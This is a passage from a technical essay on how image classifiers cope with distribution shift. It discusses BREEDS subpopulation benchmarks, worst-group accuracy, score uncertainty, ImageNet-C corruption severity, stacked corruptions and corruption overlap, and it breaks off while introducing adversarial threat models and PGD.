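The transformer scores worst in every column. But on Living-17, a line fitted on the logit scale to the other four networks predicts 42.6% for a network with the transformer's source accuracy, almost exactly what the transformer scored. By this measure it is less accurate than the others but no less robust. The same calculation on Non-living-26 predicts 33.1%, and the transformer scored 30.3%. Four networks are far too few for a dependable baseline, and the close match on Living-17 is partly luck.

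One of the main findings of the BREEDS paper was that networks with higher source accuracy typically kept a larger share of it on the target, which is to say they had higher relative accuracy. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that more accurate models also tend to be more robust. In the newer results, the five networks also rank in the same order by source accuracy and by relative accuracy, on both Living-17 and Non-living-26. But if ordinary networks lie along a line like the one above, relative accuracy rises with source accuracy even though no network is above the line. Anyone using the model benefits from the gain on the target, but the gain isn't evidence that the better networks handle new subclasses differently.

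A change to training can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering both accuracies, if target accuracy falls by less than the curve predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the difference in target accuracy $\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$, where $f'$ is the model with the change and $f$ is the same model without it. (It is unrelated to the ratio with a similar name.) On a test of small changes between video frames, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the curve, but among ResNet-50s the same kind of training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points. A useful change needs both $\rho$ and $\tau$ to be positive.

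### Worst-group accuracy

The scores so far average over superclasses, so they can hide a complete failure on one of them. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group $g$,

$$\min_g\ \mathbb P(f(x)=y\mid g).$$

In the 25-type ImageNet test by Su and colleagues, a ResNet-50 averaged 60.7% accuracy on unseen subclasses, but its worst-group accuracy was 5.3%, on big cats. It also scored below 20% on bears and fungi.

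Worst-group accuracy depends on how finely one divides the data, so a published figure means little without a definition of the groups. For example, the target bears in Living-17 are polar bears and brown bears. A model that recognized every brown bear and no polar bears would score 50% if the groups are superclasses and 0% if they are subclasses.

The minimum is also biased downwards, especially when groups are small. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 57% on each of the 17 superclasses in Living-17. With 100 target pictures per superclass, the lowest observed score would average about 48% by chance alone. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports worst-group accuracies on nine datasets. On NICO++, three of the methods scored exactly 33.3% and both versions of the paper's own method scored exactly 50.0%, with no variation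 between runs. Such round fractions suggest that the worst group contained only a handful of pictures, in which case one more correct answer would have changed the score a lot.

An equally weighted average of the group accuracies is a steadier alternative to worst-group accuracy. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) uses this "adjusted accuracy" as its main score, partly because an average changes smoothly, which the paper's mathematical analysis requires. In its experiments, adjusted accuracy and worst-group accuracy tended to rise together. BREEDS tasks have the same number of test pictures for every superclass, so their ordinary target accuracy is already an equally weighted average across superclasses. Reporting it with the per-superclass scores would let readers see whether accuracy collapses on any superclass without relying on a single noisy minimum.

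### What the first BREEDS networks scored

In 2020, Santurkar and colleagues trained six networks on the source subclasses: AlexNet, VGG-11, three sizes of ResNet and DenseNet-121. Most lost more than 30 points on the target. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Task | Source (%) | Target (%) | Drop (points) | Relative accuracy | Target after retraining the last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
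| Entity-13 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 29.1 | 68% | 79.3 |
| Entity-30 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 38.1 | 57% | 77.6 |
| Living-17 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 34.2 | 63% | 86.0 |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 46.3 | 47% | 76.6 |

DenseNet-121 was more accurate than the human annotators on source pictures and less accurate on target pictures, but that comparison used an easier task than the one in this table. Santurkar and colleagues compared only the probabilities the network gave to the two superclasses on offer and counted the higher one as its answer. A network that mistook a papillon for a wolf in the full task could still be right when the choice was between dog and crab. The annotators' own drop in accuracy from source to target pictures was within the margin of error on Entity-30 and Living-17.

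### Two reference points

A target accuracy of 58% could mean that the network never learned to detect the visual features of the new subclasses, or that it detects those features but predicts the wrong class from them. Santurkar and colleagues used two further measurements to distinguish these possibilities.

A network like ResNet-50 turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers, called features, and its last layer combines them into a score for each superclass. For the first measurement, Santurkar and colleagues kept the features fixed and retrained only the last layer on training pictures of the target subclasses. For the second, they trained a whole network from scratch on the same pictures. Any improvement from retraining the last layer comes from using the existing features better. If the network trained from scratch does better still, the original network lacks some useful features.

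Retraining the last layer raised target accuracy on Living-17 from 58.2% to 86.0%, recovering 81% of the drop. It recovered 75% on Non-living-26, 69% on Entity-30 and 58% on Entity-13. Networks trained entirely on the target were more accurate still on all four tasks. So most of the loss came from how the last layer used the features, and a smaller part from features the network had not learned from the source images.

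I would not read the 86% as a score on unseen subclasses, because the retraining used about 44,200 labelled pictures of them. It is also slightly too high, because Santurkar and colleagues tried 13 learning rates and chose the one with the best accuracy on the test pictures. With 2,048 weights per superclass, the last layer can learn to recognize polar bears from features that were not used to recognize the training bears. The retrained score therefore shows that the features contain enough information to identify polar bears, but the network may not represent them as similar to other bears.

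### Changes to training

Santurkar and colleagues also tested four training methods that others had developed to make networks less sensitive to altered pictures:

- Adversarial training replaces each training picture with a copy that has a small perturbation computed to fool the network. They tried two size limits, 0.5 and 1.
- Stylized training uses pictures repainted in other styles, which makes texture less useful and pushes the network to rely on shape.
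- Gaussian noise adds random grain to the training pictures.
- Erasing hides a random block, covering 2% to 33% of the picture, in half of the training pictures.

The results for ResNet-18 on Living-17 are typical. The adversarial row uses the smaller limit.

| Training | Source (%) | Target (%) | Relative accuracy | Target after retraining the last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0 | 58.2 | 63% | 83.4 |
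| Adversarial | 90.4 | 55.8 | 62% | 83.0 |
| Erasing | 93.1 | 59.6 | 64% | 85.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.1 | 46.2 | 58% | 77.3 |
| Stylized | 79.2 | 44.0 | 55% | 72.7 |

Adversarial training and erasing sometimes raised relative accuracy, but by less than two points in the published tables. The largest gain was for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Entity-13, from 68.3% to 70.1%. Its target accuracy rose by only half a point, and most of the gain in relative accuracy came from lower source accuracy. On Living-17, adversarial training lowered relative accuracy for both networks.

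The benefit of adversarial training was clearer after retraining the last layer, at least in the larger network. With the smaller limit on perturbation size, retrained ResNet-50s gained between 0.8 and 2.3 points over standard training, reaching 87.2% on Living-17. Retrained ResNet-18s did slightly worse than with standard training on all four tasks. Adversarial training may produce features that are easier to reuse for new subclasses, but apparently only if the network is large enough. Results from two network sizes are weak evidence for that.

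Gaussian noise and stylized training did much worse, lowering source and target accuracy by about ten points or more in most cases. Relative accuracy probably makes them look worse than they are, because ordinary networks with low source accuracy also have low relative accuracy. The transformer trained by Su and colleagues had about the same source accuracy on Living-17, 79.8%, and kept only 53% of it, so their 58% and 55% look unremarkable or even slightly good. This comparison is rough because the two groups trained their networks differently. A fair test would train ordinary networks to about 80% source accuracy with the original method.

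After retraining, stylized training gave the lowest accuracy on every task and for both networks, several points below Gaussian noise, although it had been ahead of Gaussian noise on Entity-13 and Entity-30 before retraining. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture is an important feature for these tasks, which seems plausible because the superclasses include snakes, butterflies and cats. Discouraging a network from using texture may remove information it needs for new subclasses. However, the researchers did not tune the four methods thoroughly, and they expected that weaker or stronger Gaussian noise could match adversarial training.

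### Results from 2025 and 2026

Networks trained from scratch have improved little on these tasks. In the original paper, a ResNet-34 reached target accuracies of 59.7% on Living-17 and 43.0% on Non-living-26. The best results from Su and colleagues in 2026 are 61.4% and 46.5%, both from a ResNet-18. The newer ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 did no better than the older designs, though Su and colleagues were studying the networks' confidence rather than trying to set accuracy records.

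*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* tries a different kind of network, also trained from scratch. An ordinary classifier can stop learning once a few features separate its training classes, whereas a generative classifier has to model the whole picture. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures when given a label. To classify a new picture, it adds noise, removes it under each possible label, and picks the label that gives the smallest error. The main results are on other datasets. On CelebA, the generative classifier had higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary networks with similar source accuracy, which is positive effective robustness. On Waterbirds, it had higher source and worst-group accuracy but stayed on the same trend line as the ordinary networks. Both datasets test rare groups, so they are weaker evidence about unseen subclasses. The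 method is also very slow because it repeats the noise removal for every label, and the paper describes the amount of computation as impractical.

In other recent work, To and colleagues start with a pretrained ResNet-50, train it further, and replace its last layer with 15 small classifiers. Each classifier learns one point, or prototype, per class and labels a picture by its distance from these prototypes. The classifiers train on different random subsets of held-out data, with a penalty for prototypes that resemble each other, and the model averages their predictions. On Living-17, worst-group accuracy was 48.0% with standard training and 53.3% with longer training and more varied pictures. Adding the 15 classifiers to the second network raised it to 63.0%. This fits the earlier evidence that the last layer causes much of the loss, but the results are not directly comparable with the from-scratch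 ones because both the score and the starting point differ.

Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, adapt CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web, using 4, 8 or 16 labelled pictures per class. They report better source and target accuracy than earlier adaptation methods on five benchmarks, including Living-17 and Entity-30. But CLIP has almost certainly seen captioned pictures of polar bears, so its target accuracy on Living-17 doesn't measure performance on unseen kinds.

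### How uncertain the scores are

The margin of just over two points for Living-17 comes from the usual 95% formula, which at 57% accuracy gives

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.57\times0.43}{1700}}\approx 2.4\text{ points}.$$

Santurkar and colleagues got the same margin for ResNet-50 on Living-17 by bootstrapping. They drew a new test set at random from the old one many times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the accuracy each time. The middle 95% of these accuracies gives the interval.

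This margin covers only new pictures of the same 34 target subclasses. Most readers want to know how the model would do on other subclasses. The 1,700 pictures are much weaker evidence for that, because the model tends to get pictures of the same subclass right or wrong together. If $s$ is the standard deviation of accuracy across the target subclasses, a rough margin is $1.96\,s/\sqrt{34}$. In the 25-type test by Su and colleagues, accuracy on unseen subclasses had a standard deviation of 24 points between types. If the Living-17 subclasses varied that much, the margin would be about eight points. The real margin may well be smaller, since the 25 types had very unequal numbers of training subclasses and Living-17 is balanced.

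A better bootstrap for Living-17 keeps the 17 superclasses fixed, resamples the two target subclasses in each superclass with replacement, and then resamples images within the drawn subclasses. It still underestimates the uncertainty, because resampling $n$ items reproduces on average only $(n-1)/n$ of their true variance, which is half for two subclasses. Entity-13 has ten target subclasses per superclass, so the same procedure reproduces 90% there.

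The more reliable method is to make several new random splits, retrain the model on each, and report the spread of scores. One extra split takes almost no extra work, because a reference model trained entirely on the target subclasses can be tested on the source subclasses, which reverses the original split. Unlike bootstrapping the test pictures, making new splits also changes the training subclasses. But all the splits reuse the same 68 ImageNet classes, so they can't show how the model would handle an animal outside that set.

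Scores also vary with training. Santurkar and colleagues measured 58.2% target accuracy on Living-17 for both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. On the same split, Su and colleagues found ResNet-18 ahead of ResNet-50 by 4.6 points. The two groups trained their models differently, and Su and colleagues' figures come from single runs. A lead of a few points in one paper is therefore weak evidence that one design is more robust than another.

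When two models are tested on the same pictures, comparing them picture by picture is better than checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose they score 57% and 59% on Living-17, and exactly one of them is right on 340 of the 1,700 pictures. The margin on the two-point difference is then about 2.1 points, compared with 3.3 if each model had its own independent test set. This added precision applies only to the split tested, and the other model could still score higher on a different one.

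Worst-group accuracy needs a slightly different bootstrap. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) recalculates the minimum over all groups in each resample, so the worst group can change between resamples. Choosing the worst group once and resampling only that group would miss these changes. Recalculating the minimum doesn't remove its downward bias, though, and each resample adds noise that tends to push the minimum lower still.

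Effective robustness depends on source accuracy, target accuracy and the fitted baseline, and all three are uncertain. Taori and colleagues compute a 99.5% Clopper-Pearson interval for each model's accuracy, calculated exactly from the number of correct answers, and bootstrap the baseline 1,000 times. For a BREEDS task, the baseline could easily be the largest source of error if there are only five or six ordinary networks to fit it to.

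## Adding noise and other corruptions at controlled levels

Testing a model on grainy pictures of unfamiliar dogs requires adding a chosen amount of grain to the BREEDS pictures. Researchers usually do this with ImageNet-C, using either its programs or its ready-made files. Both benchmarks use ImageNet's validation pictures, so the files already include 75 corrupted copies of every BREEDS test picture, or 127,500 pictures for the target side of Living-17.

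### ImageNet-C and its score

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Poor light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A badly focused or moving camera, patterned glass |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, mist, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelate, JPEG | Odd lighting, local stretching, enlargement of a small picture, file compression |

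Hendrycks and Dietterich applied each corruption at severities 1 to 5 to all 50,000 validation images, producing 3.75 million test images. Each severity is a fixed setting of the program, ranging from damage that hardly matters to damage that leaves little of the object visible. Some corruptions also have a random element. For example, the fog pattern differs from image to image.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions. They provide four more for tuning a method, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation.

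The benchmark's score compares a classifier with AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^5E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^5E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7%, so it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

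Dividing by AlexNet's error rate adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others, but it also gives the same reduction in errors more weight on corruptions where AlexNet makes fewer errors. Suppose AlexNet gets 90% of noisy pictures wrong and 60% of brightened ones. Cutting a network's error rate by six percentage points on each would lower its corruption error by 6.7 points for noise and 10 for brightness.

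A network can also have a low mCE just because it makes few errors on clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version that counts only the added errors:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s}\big(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}.$$

On this measure ResNet-50 averages 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet. DenseNet-121 averages 92.8%, although its clean error is higher than ResNet-50's (25.6% against 23.9%). The relative score, like the drop in points on BREEDS, favours weak networks, because AlexNet has only 56.5 points of clean accuracy to lose and ResNet-50 has 76.1.

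AlexNet's published error rates are for the 1,000-class task. A BREEDS task has far fewer labels, so computing an mCE for it requires training and testing an AlexNet on that task too. Reporting accuracy at every severity is simpler and loses less information.

### What a severity number measures

Severity 3 of fog and severity 3 of Gaussian noise are not equal amounts of corruption, because their settings have no common unit. In the public ImageNet-C code, severity 3 of Gaussian noise means a standard deviation of 0.18 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Severity 3 of fog means a strength of 2.5 and a texture setting of 1.7, and severity 4 changes only the texture setting.

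The effects on a classifier differ just as much. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an Inception v3 network on corrupted ImageNet pictures. Averaged over the five severities, its accuracy was 68.6% with changed brightness, 60.0% with fog, 40.3% with Gaussian noise and 26.4% with frosted-glass blur. A model may seem to handle fog better than noise "at the same severity" only because of how the settings were chosen.

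One way to set a level is to use the program's parameter as it is. This takes no extra work, anyone can repeat it, and it works well for comparing models on one corruption. Many papers use the top setting. *Not Every Correction Helps* (2026), for example, runs its main experiments only at severity 5, with 5,000 pictures per corruption. But a fixed parameter doesn't have the same effect on every picture, since brightening makes objects easier to see in a dark photograph and harder to see in a bright one.

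That example comes from Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, who set levels by the effect on human vision instead. They use visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula for how much of a picture's visible information survives a change. The level of damage to a picture $x$ that becomes $x'$ is

$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\max(0,\,1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x')),$$

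which is 0 for an untouched picture and 1 when no visual information is left. Shen and colleagues draw program settings at random, corrupt the pictures, and sort the results by $\Delta_v$. They then fit a smooth curve of accuracy against $\Delta_v$ and take the area under it, which is the average accuracy over the whole range of visible damage.

They found that ImageNet-C's five severity levels cover only part of this range for several corruptions. They divided the range into 40 equal bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images.

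VIF is still a formula, so Shen and colleagues also measured people directly. They recruited 7,718 participants, showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked for one of 16 categories. This gave about 70,000 answers on pictures with 14 types of corruption. No network matched people across the full range of corruption levels, and the few that beat them did so by small margins at particular levels. With data like these, a benchmark builder could choose levels that reduce people's accuracy equally. However, the data are costly to collect, and VIF suits changes to pixel values but not geometric changes such as rotation.

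The remaining way is to fix the accuracy that a chosen classifier loses. Su and colleagues did this to compare corruption with unseen subclasses at equal accuracy loss. Suppose a model is right on 90% of clean pictures, and a corruption gives these results:

| Severity | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 90 | 85 | 78 | 66 | 52 | 35 |
| Loss (points) | 0 | 5 | 12 | 24 | 38 | 55 |

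If unseen subclasses cost the model 30 points, the matching level lies between severities 3 and 4. Drawing a straight line between those two results gives

$$3+\frac{30-24}{38-24}=3.43.$$

The same interpolation works for any other quantity measured at each severity. If the model's average confidence is 80% at severity 3 and 73% at severity 4, its estimated confidence at the matched level is $80-0.43\times7=77\%$. This estimate doesn't require images at severity 3.43. Anyone who needs such images can interpolate the program's settings, but should then measure the accuracy again, because it may not fall linearly between two settings.

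A matched level applies only to one model on one task. The same noise might lower a different network's accuracy by 20 points, and the drop on Living-17 will differ from the drop on the 1,000-class task.

Matching also limits which corruptions can be used. Su and colleagues keep a corruption only if at least one of its five severities lowers accuracy by less than the loss to be matched and at least one lowers it by more. If that loss is 30 points, for example, a brightness change that lowers accuracy by 15 points at severity 5 is too weak, and a blur that lowers it by 35 at severity 1 is too strong. This rule left 14 of the 15 corruptions in the 25-type ImageNet test, 11 in each BREEDS task and only three in iNaturalist, where unseen species reduced accuracy so little that most corruptions reduced it more even at severity 1.

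The corruptions that remain are therefore not a random sample. A large target loss excludes the gentle corruptions and a small one excludes the harsh ones, so averages for two datasets can differ because they cover different corruptions. The harsh ones are easy to recover by running the program at settings below severity 1, because the loss is zero for a clean picture and rises as the corruption gets stronger. The gentle ones need settings beyond severity 5, and some may not reach the target loss at any setting.

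### Results at one level and at the next

Testing at a single noise level can be misleading, because the model that does best with mild noise often doesn't do best with strong noise, as Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) found in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*. They made eleven versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with Gaussian noise rising from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.08. They trained networks on the clean digits and those with the mildest noise, using standard training and more than 20 methods designed to help with shifted data. For each method, they trained 20 networks, picked the three most accurate at noise level 0.32, and tested those three at the next two levels.

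| Network | Training method | Accuracy at 0.32 (%) | At 0.40 (%) | At 0.48 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Spectral decoupling | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50 | VREx | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |
| Small network | Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| Small network | CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |

With a ResNet-50, standard training and spectral decoupling look equally good at 0.32 but are more than 20 points apart two steps later. In the small network, CAD starts just ahead of Mixup and ends more than ten points behind. Choosing the best three networks at 0.32 slightly inflates the first column, and the last column is imprecise because each figure comes from only three networks (the standard ResNet-50s varied by about 15 points). Neither problem is big enough to explain falls of 20 to 40 points.

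Li and colleagues also found that the standard network relied on small local details of the digits, which noise destroys suddenly once it is strong enough, while a CAD network relied more on the digits' overall shape.

Doing well at a strong level doesn't guarantee doing well at a mild one either. Training on clean digits plus very noisy ones helped with all the milder noise. But training on upright digits plus the most strongly rotated ones left networks weak at some smaller angles, and at the smallest angles could make them worse than networks trained only on upright digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, adding the darkest and grainiest versions to the training data lowered accuracy even on clean pictures.

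Pretraining on a huge collection of data did not protect against noise. Li and colleagues trained a new last layer on CLIP's features using clean digits, then compared the result with a network trained on the digits from scratch. Both did well on clean digits, but at the mildest noise level, 0.08, the gap between the ResNet-50 versions grew by more than 40 points in favour of the network trained from scratch.

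These are simple tasks, but a newer benchmark shows similar reversals on ImageNet classes with more realistic changes. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, use a diffusion model that generates pictures from text. For each class and each type of change, such as "dog" and "heavy snow", they train a small set of extra weights, $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$, that pushes the generator towards the change. The generator then runs with weights

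$$\theta^*=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}},$$

where the scale $s$ can take any value, so snow can build up gradually around the same dog. The extra weights stay off for the first quarter of the generation steps, which fix most of the layout, so that the object keeps its shape. The published set has 14 changes, eight of style (cartoon, tattoo, sculpture and so on) and six of weather, with 192,168 pictures of 100 ImageNet classes.

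Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. The rankings were stable across scales for the cartoon style but changed for the painting style, where a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than competing classifiers at a low scale and more at a high one. The team also recorded each picture's failure point, the smallest $s$ at which the classifier gets it wrong. Failures from snow accumulated gradually, while many from the cartoon style occurred together around $s=1.5$, possibly because the classifier switched to ImageNet's "comic book" class.

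When $s$ is large, a generated picture may no longer show the right object, and the benchmark would then count a correct answer as an error. Dünkel and colleagues built a filter that removed 88% of such pictures in a hand-labelled sample, but also 12% of the good ones. A user study found that about 1% of the pictures left after filtering still didn't show their class. Heavy snow may also add other things the generator associates with snow, so a failure isn't always due to the intended change. The scale is also a program parameter, so $s=2$ for fog isn't equivalent to $s=2$ for cartoons, just as the two severities in ImageNet-C aren't equivalent.

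### Stacking corruptions

Real photographs often have several defects at once. A drone's camera may shake in fog, and its software then compresses the picture. To imitate this, benchmark builders apply one corruption to the output of another, and the order changes the result.

The order in which noise and blur are applied changes how much noise remains in an image $x$. If a blur $B$ replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its eight neighbours, then, before any clipping, adding noise $n$ before the blur gives $B(x+n)=Bx+Bn$, while adding it afterwards gives $Bx+n$. Averaging nine independent values divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt9=3$, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 falls to 0.06 if it is added before the blur and stays at 0.18 if it is added afterwards. Blurring first is closer to what a camera does, because the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds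 noise.

Clipping adds another difference. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so if noise adds 0.3 to a pixel at 0.9, the program stores 1.0 instead of 1.2. Darkening the picture by 0.3 afterwards gives 0.7, instead of the 0.9 it would have given without clipping. Resizing matters for the same reason as blur. Shrinking a picture to half its width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels halves any noise already in it, so the same noise setting is much milder when applied to the original photograph than to the small version the classifier receives.

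Saving a corrupted picture can corrupt it further. The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so the pictures in the Gaussian noise folder were compressed after the noise was added. Ford and colleagues compared these files with pictures corrupted in memory and passed straight to the network. At severity 5 of Gaussian noise, an Inception v3 trained on noisy pictures classified 57% of pictures correctly when they were corrupted in memory, but only 10% of the published files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

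Averaged over the five severities, noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% on images corrupted in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the files. Someone testing on the files alone would conclude that the training had barely worked. A corrupted BREEDS score is therefore hard to interpret unless its author reports which version the model was tested on, the order of the corruptions, and the size of the images when they were corrupted.

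Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, tested classifiers on images with two corruptions applied one after the other, in both orders. They made one clean and 68 corrupted test sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images each, and most of the corrupted sets have two corruptions. The pairs combine salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, with either Gaussian noise or a rotation of 30 or 60 degrees in either direction. The noise levels are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.

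Dai and Berleant score a classifier by its mean accuracy $\mu$ over the 69 sets and by the coefficient of variation, $100\,\sigma/\mu$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of accuracy between sets. A good classifier has a high mean and a low variation. Both scores are needed because a classifier that is equally poor on every set also has a low variation. When they trained ResNet-50 on corrupted pictures, its variation tended to improve while its mean accuracy fell. Both scores pool all the test sets, so they don't show how much the order of two corruptions mattered.

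Other stacked tests use a few hand-picked pairs of changes. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) built four datasets with two simultaneous changes each, including one of ImageNet pictures with altered contrast and fog. Adding a second corruption nearly always makes the test harder, though, so a low score might reflect the particular combination or just the greater total damage.

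Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, control for this by holding accuracy constant. Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions, applies two ImageNet-C corruptions in a set order, each at a severity between 0 and 5 in steps of 0.25. To find out how hard each combination was, they tested a trained ResNet-50 on 5,000 pictures for every ordered pair of corruptions and every pair of severities:

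$$15\times14\times21^2\times5{,}000\approx463\text{ million corrupted pictures}.$$

They then chose combinations for easy, medium and hard versions, on which ResNet-50 scores about 34%, 17% and 2% respectively. A run begins with one corruption alone and gradually replaces it with another. Each step changes one of the two by 0.25, either lowering the old corruption or raising the new one, whichever keeps ResNet-50's accuracy closer to the target.

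Press and colleagues wanted to test methods that keep adjusting a network to unlabelled test pictures as they arrive. Their benchmark holds difficulty constant, so a long decline in accuracy must come from the adjusting rather than from harder pictures. One such method, ETA, had reached 43.8% accuracy on a sequence of severity-5 corruptions, against 18.0% for the unadjusted network. On the medium version of the benchmark, where runs are ten times as long, ETA averaged 1.1% and the unadjusted network 17.3%.

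The calibration holds only for networks like the one used to set it. On the medium version, a ResNet-18 scores 12.2% and the transformer ViT-B/16 scores 42.0%. For a BREEDS task, a benchmark builder would have to repeat the calibration with a network trained on that task. Increasing the step between severities from 0.25 to 1 would reduce the work from 441 pairs of severities to 36 for each pair of corruptions.

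### Which corruptions to include

Fifteen corruptions sound like broad coverage, but if a network that resists one kind of noise also resists the others, three noise tests add little more than one. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure this. To compare corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train three copies of a network: a standard one on clean pictures, $m_1$ with half of its training pictures corrupted by $c_1$, and $m_2$ with half corrupted by $c_2$. The robustness $R_c^m$ is the relative accuracy of network $m$ under corruption $c$. The overlapping score is

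$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the tested one. Suppose the standard network keeps 50% of its accuracy under blur, a network trained on blur keeps 90%, and one trained on noise keeps 70%. Training on noise then gives half the benefit of training on blur, $20/40=0.5$. If training on blur gives 0.3 of the benefit of training on noise when the networks are tested on noise, the score is the average, 0.4. A score of 1 means that training on either corruption works as well as training on the other, and 0 means that training on one doesn't help with the other.

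Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of corruptions in ImageNet-C, using 100 of the ImageNet classes. The three noises overlapped strongly, and the corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped considerably. The results were similar for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

Three noises, four blurs and pixelation make up eight of the 15 corruptions, so a method that helps with damaged texture can improve the mCE a lot without helping much on the other seven. Laugros and colleagues checked this with four networks known for good ImageNet-C scores. The networks' average corruption error was 10 to 22 points lower than an ordinary ResNet-50's on those eight corruptions, but only 5 to 10 points lower on the rest.

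They also searched for corruptions with zero overlap with all 15, and found two. "Border" paints a band 10 to 45 pixels wide around the edge of the picture in a single random shade. "Obstruction" covers a random square, 50 to 120 pixels on a side, in the same way. These are the corruption errors of the five networks, where lower is better:

| Network | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 53 | 63 |
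| AugMix | 50 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 56 | 69 |
| ANT | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 60 | 72 |

Three of the four "robust" networks did worse than the ordinary one on both. DeepAugment, which had the largest gains on ImageNet-C, did worst.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, looked for corruptions missing from ImageNet-C without training a network for each. They measured how each corruption shifts a trained network's features, averaged over a sample of pictures, and picked new corruptions whose shifts are far from those of ImageNet-C. Several training methods built for corruption robustness lost much of their advantage on the resulting set, ImageNet-C̄, partly because their altered training pictures resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions. Some still beat ordinary training, so their gains extend beyond the original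 15 corruptions.

Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none already there. That makes sense for a general benchmark, where no one knows what defects to expect. But Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. A camera on a moving vehicle, for example, may produce images with motion blur every day but never images distorted by frosted glass. For a model with a known use, weights based on that use are better than equal weights or a set with no overlap.

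## Applying adversarial perturbations to data that have already shifted

An attacker can alter a foggy picture as easily as a clear one. Most research on attacks uses pictures from the source distribution, so it does not show whether a defence also works on corrupted pictures, drawings or photographs from a new source.

### The threat model and the attack

A threat model defines what the attacker may do. For images, it usually consists of a norm, which measures the size of a change $\delta$, and a bound $\epsilon$ on that size. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size is the largest change to any single colour value, so $\epsilon=8/255$ lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so an $\ell_2$ bound of 0.5 allows about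 2.3 steps per value if the attacker spreads the change evenly, or much larger changes to a few pixels.

Within these limits, the attacker looks for the change that most increases the model's loss $L$, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, write this as

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(f(x+\delta),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon.$$

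Solving this exactly is impractical for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, give the step as

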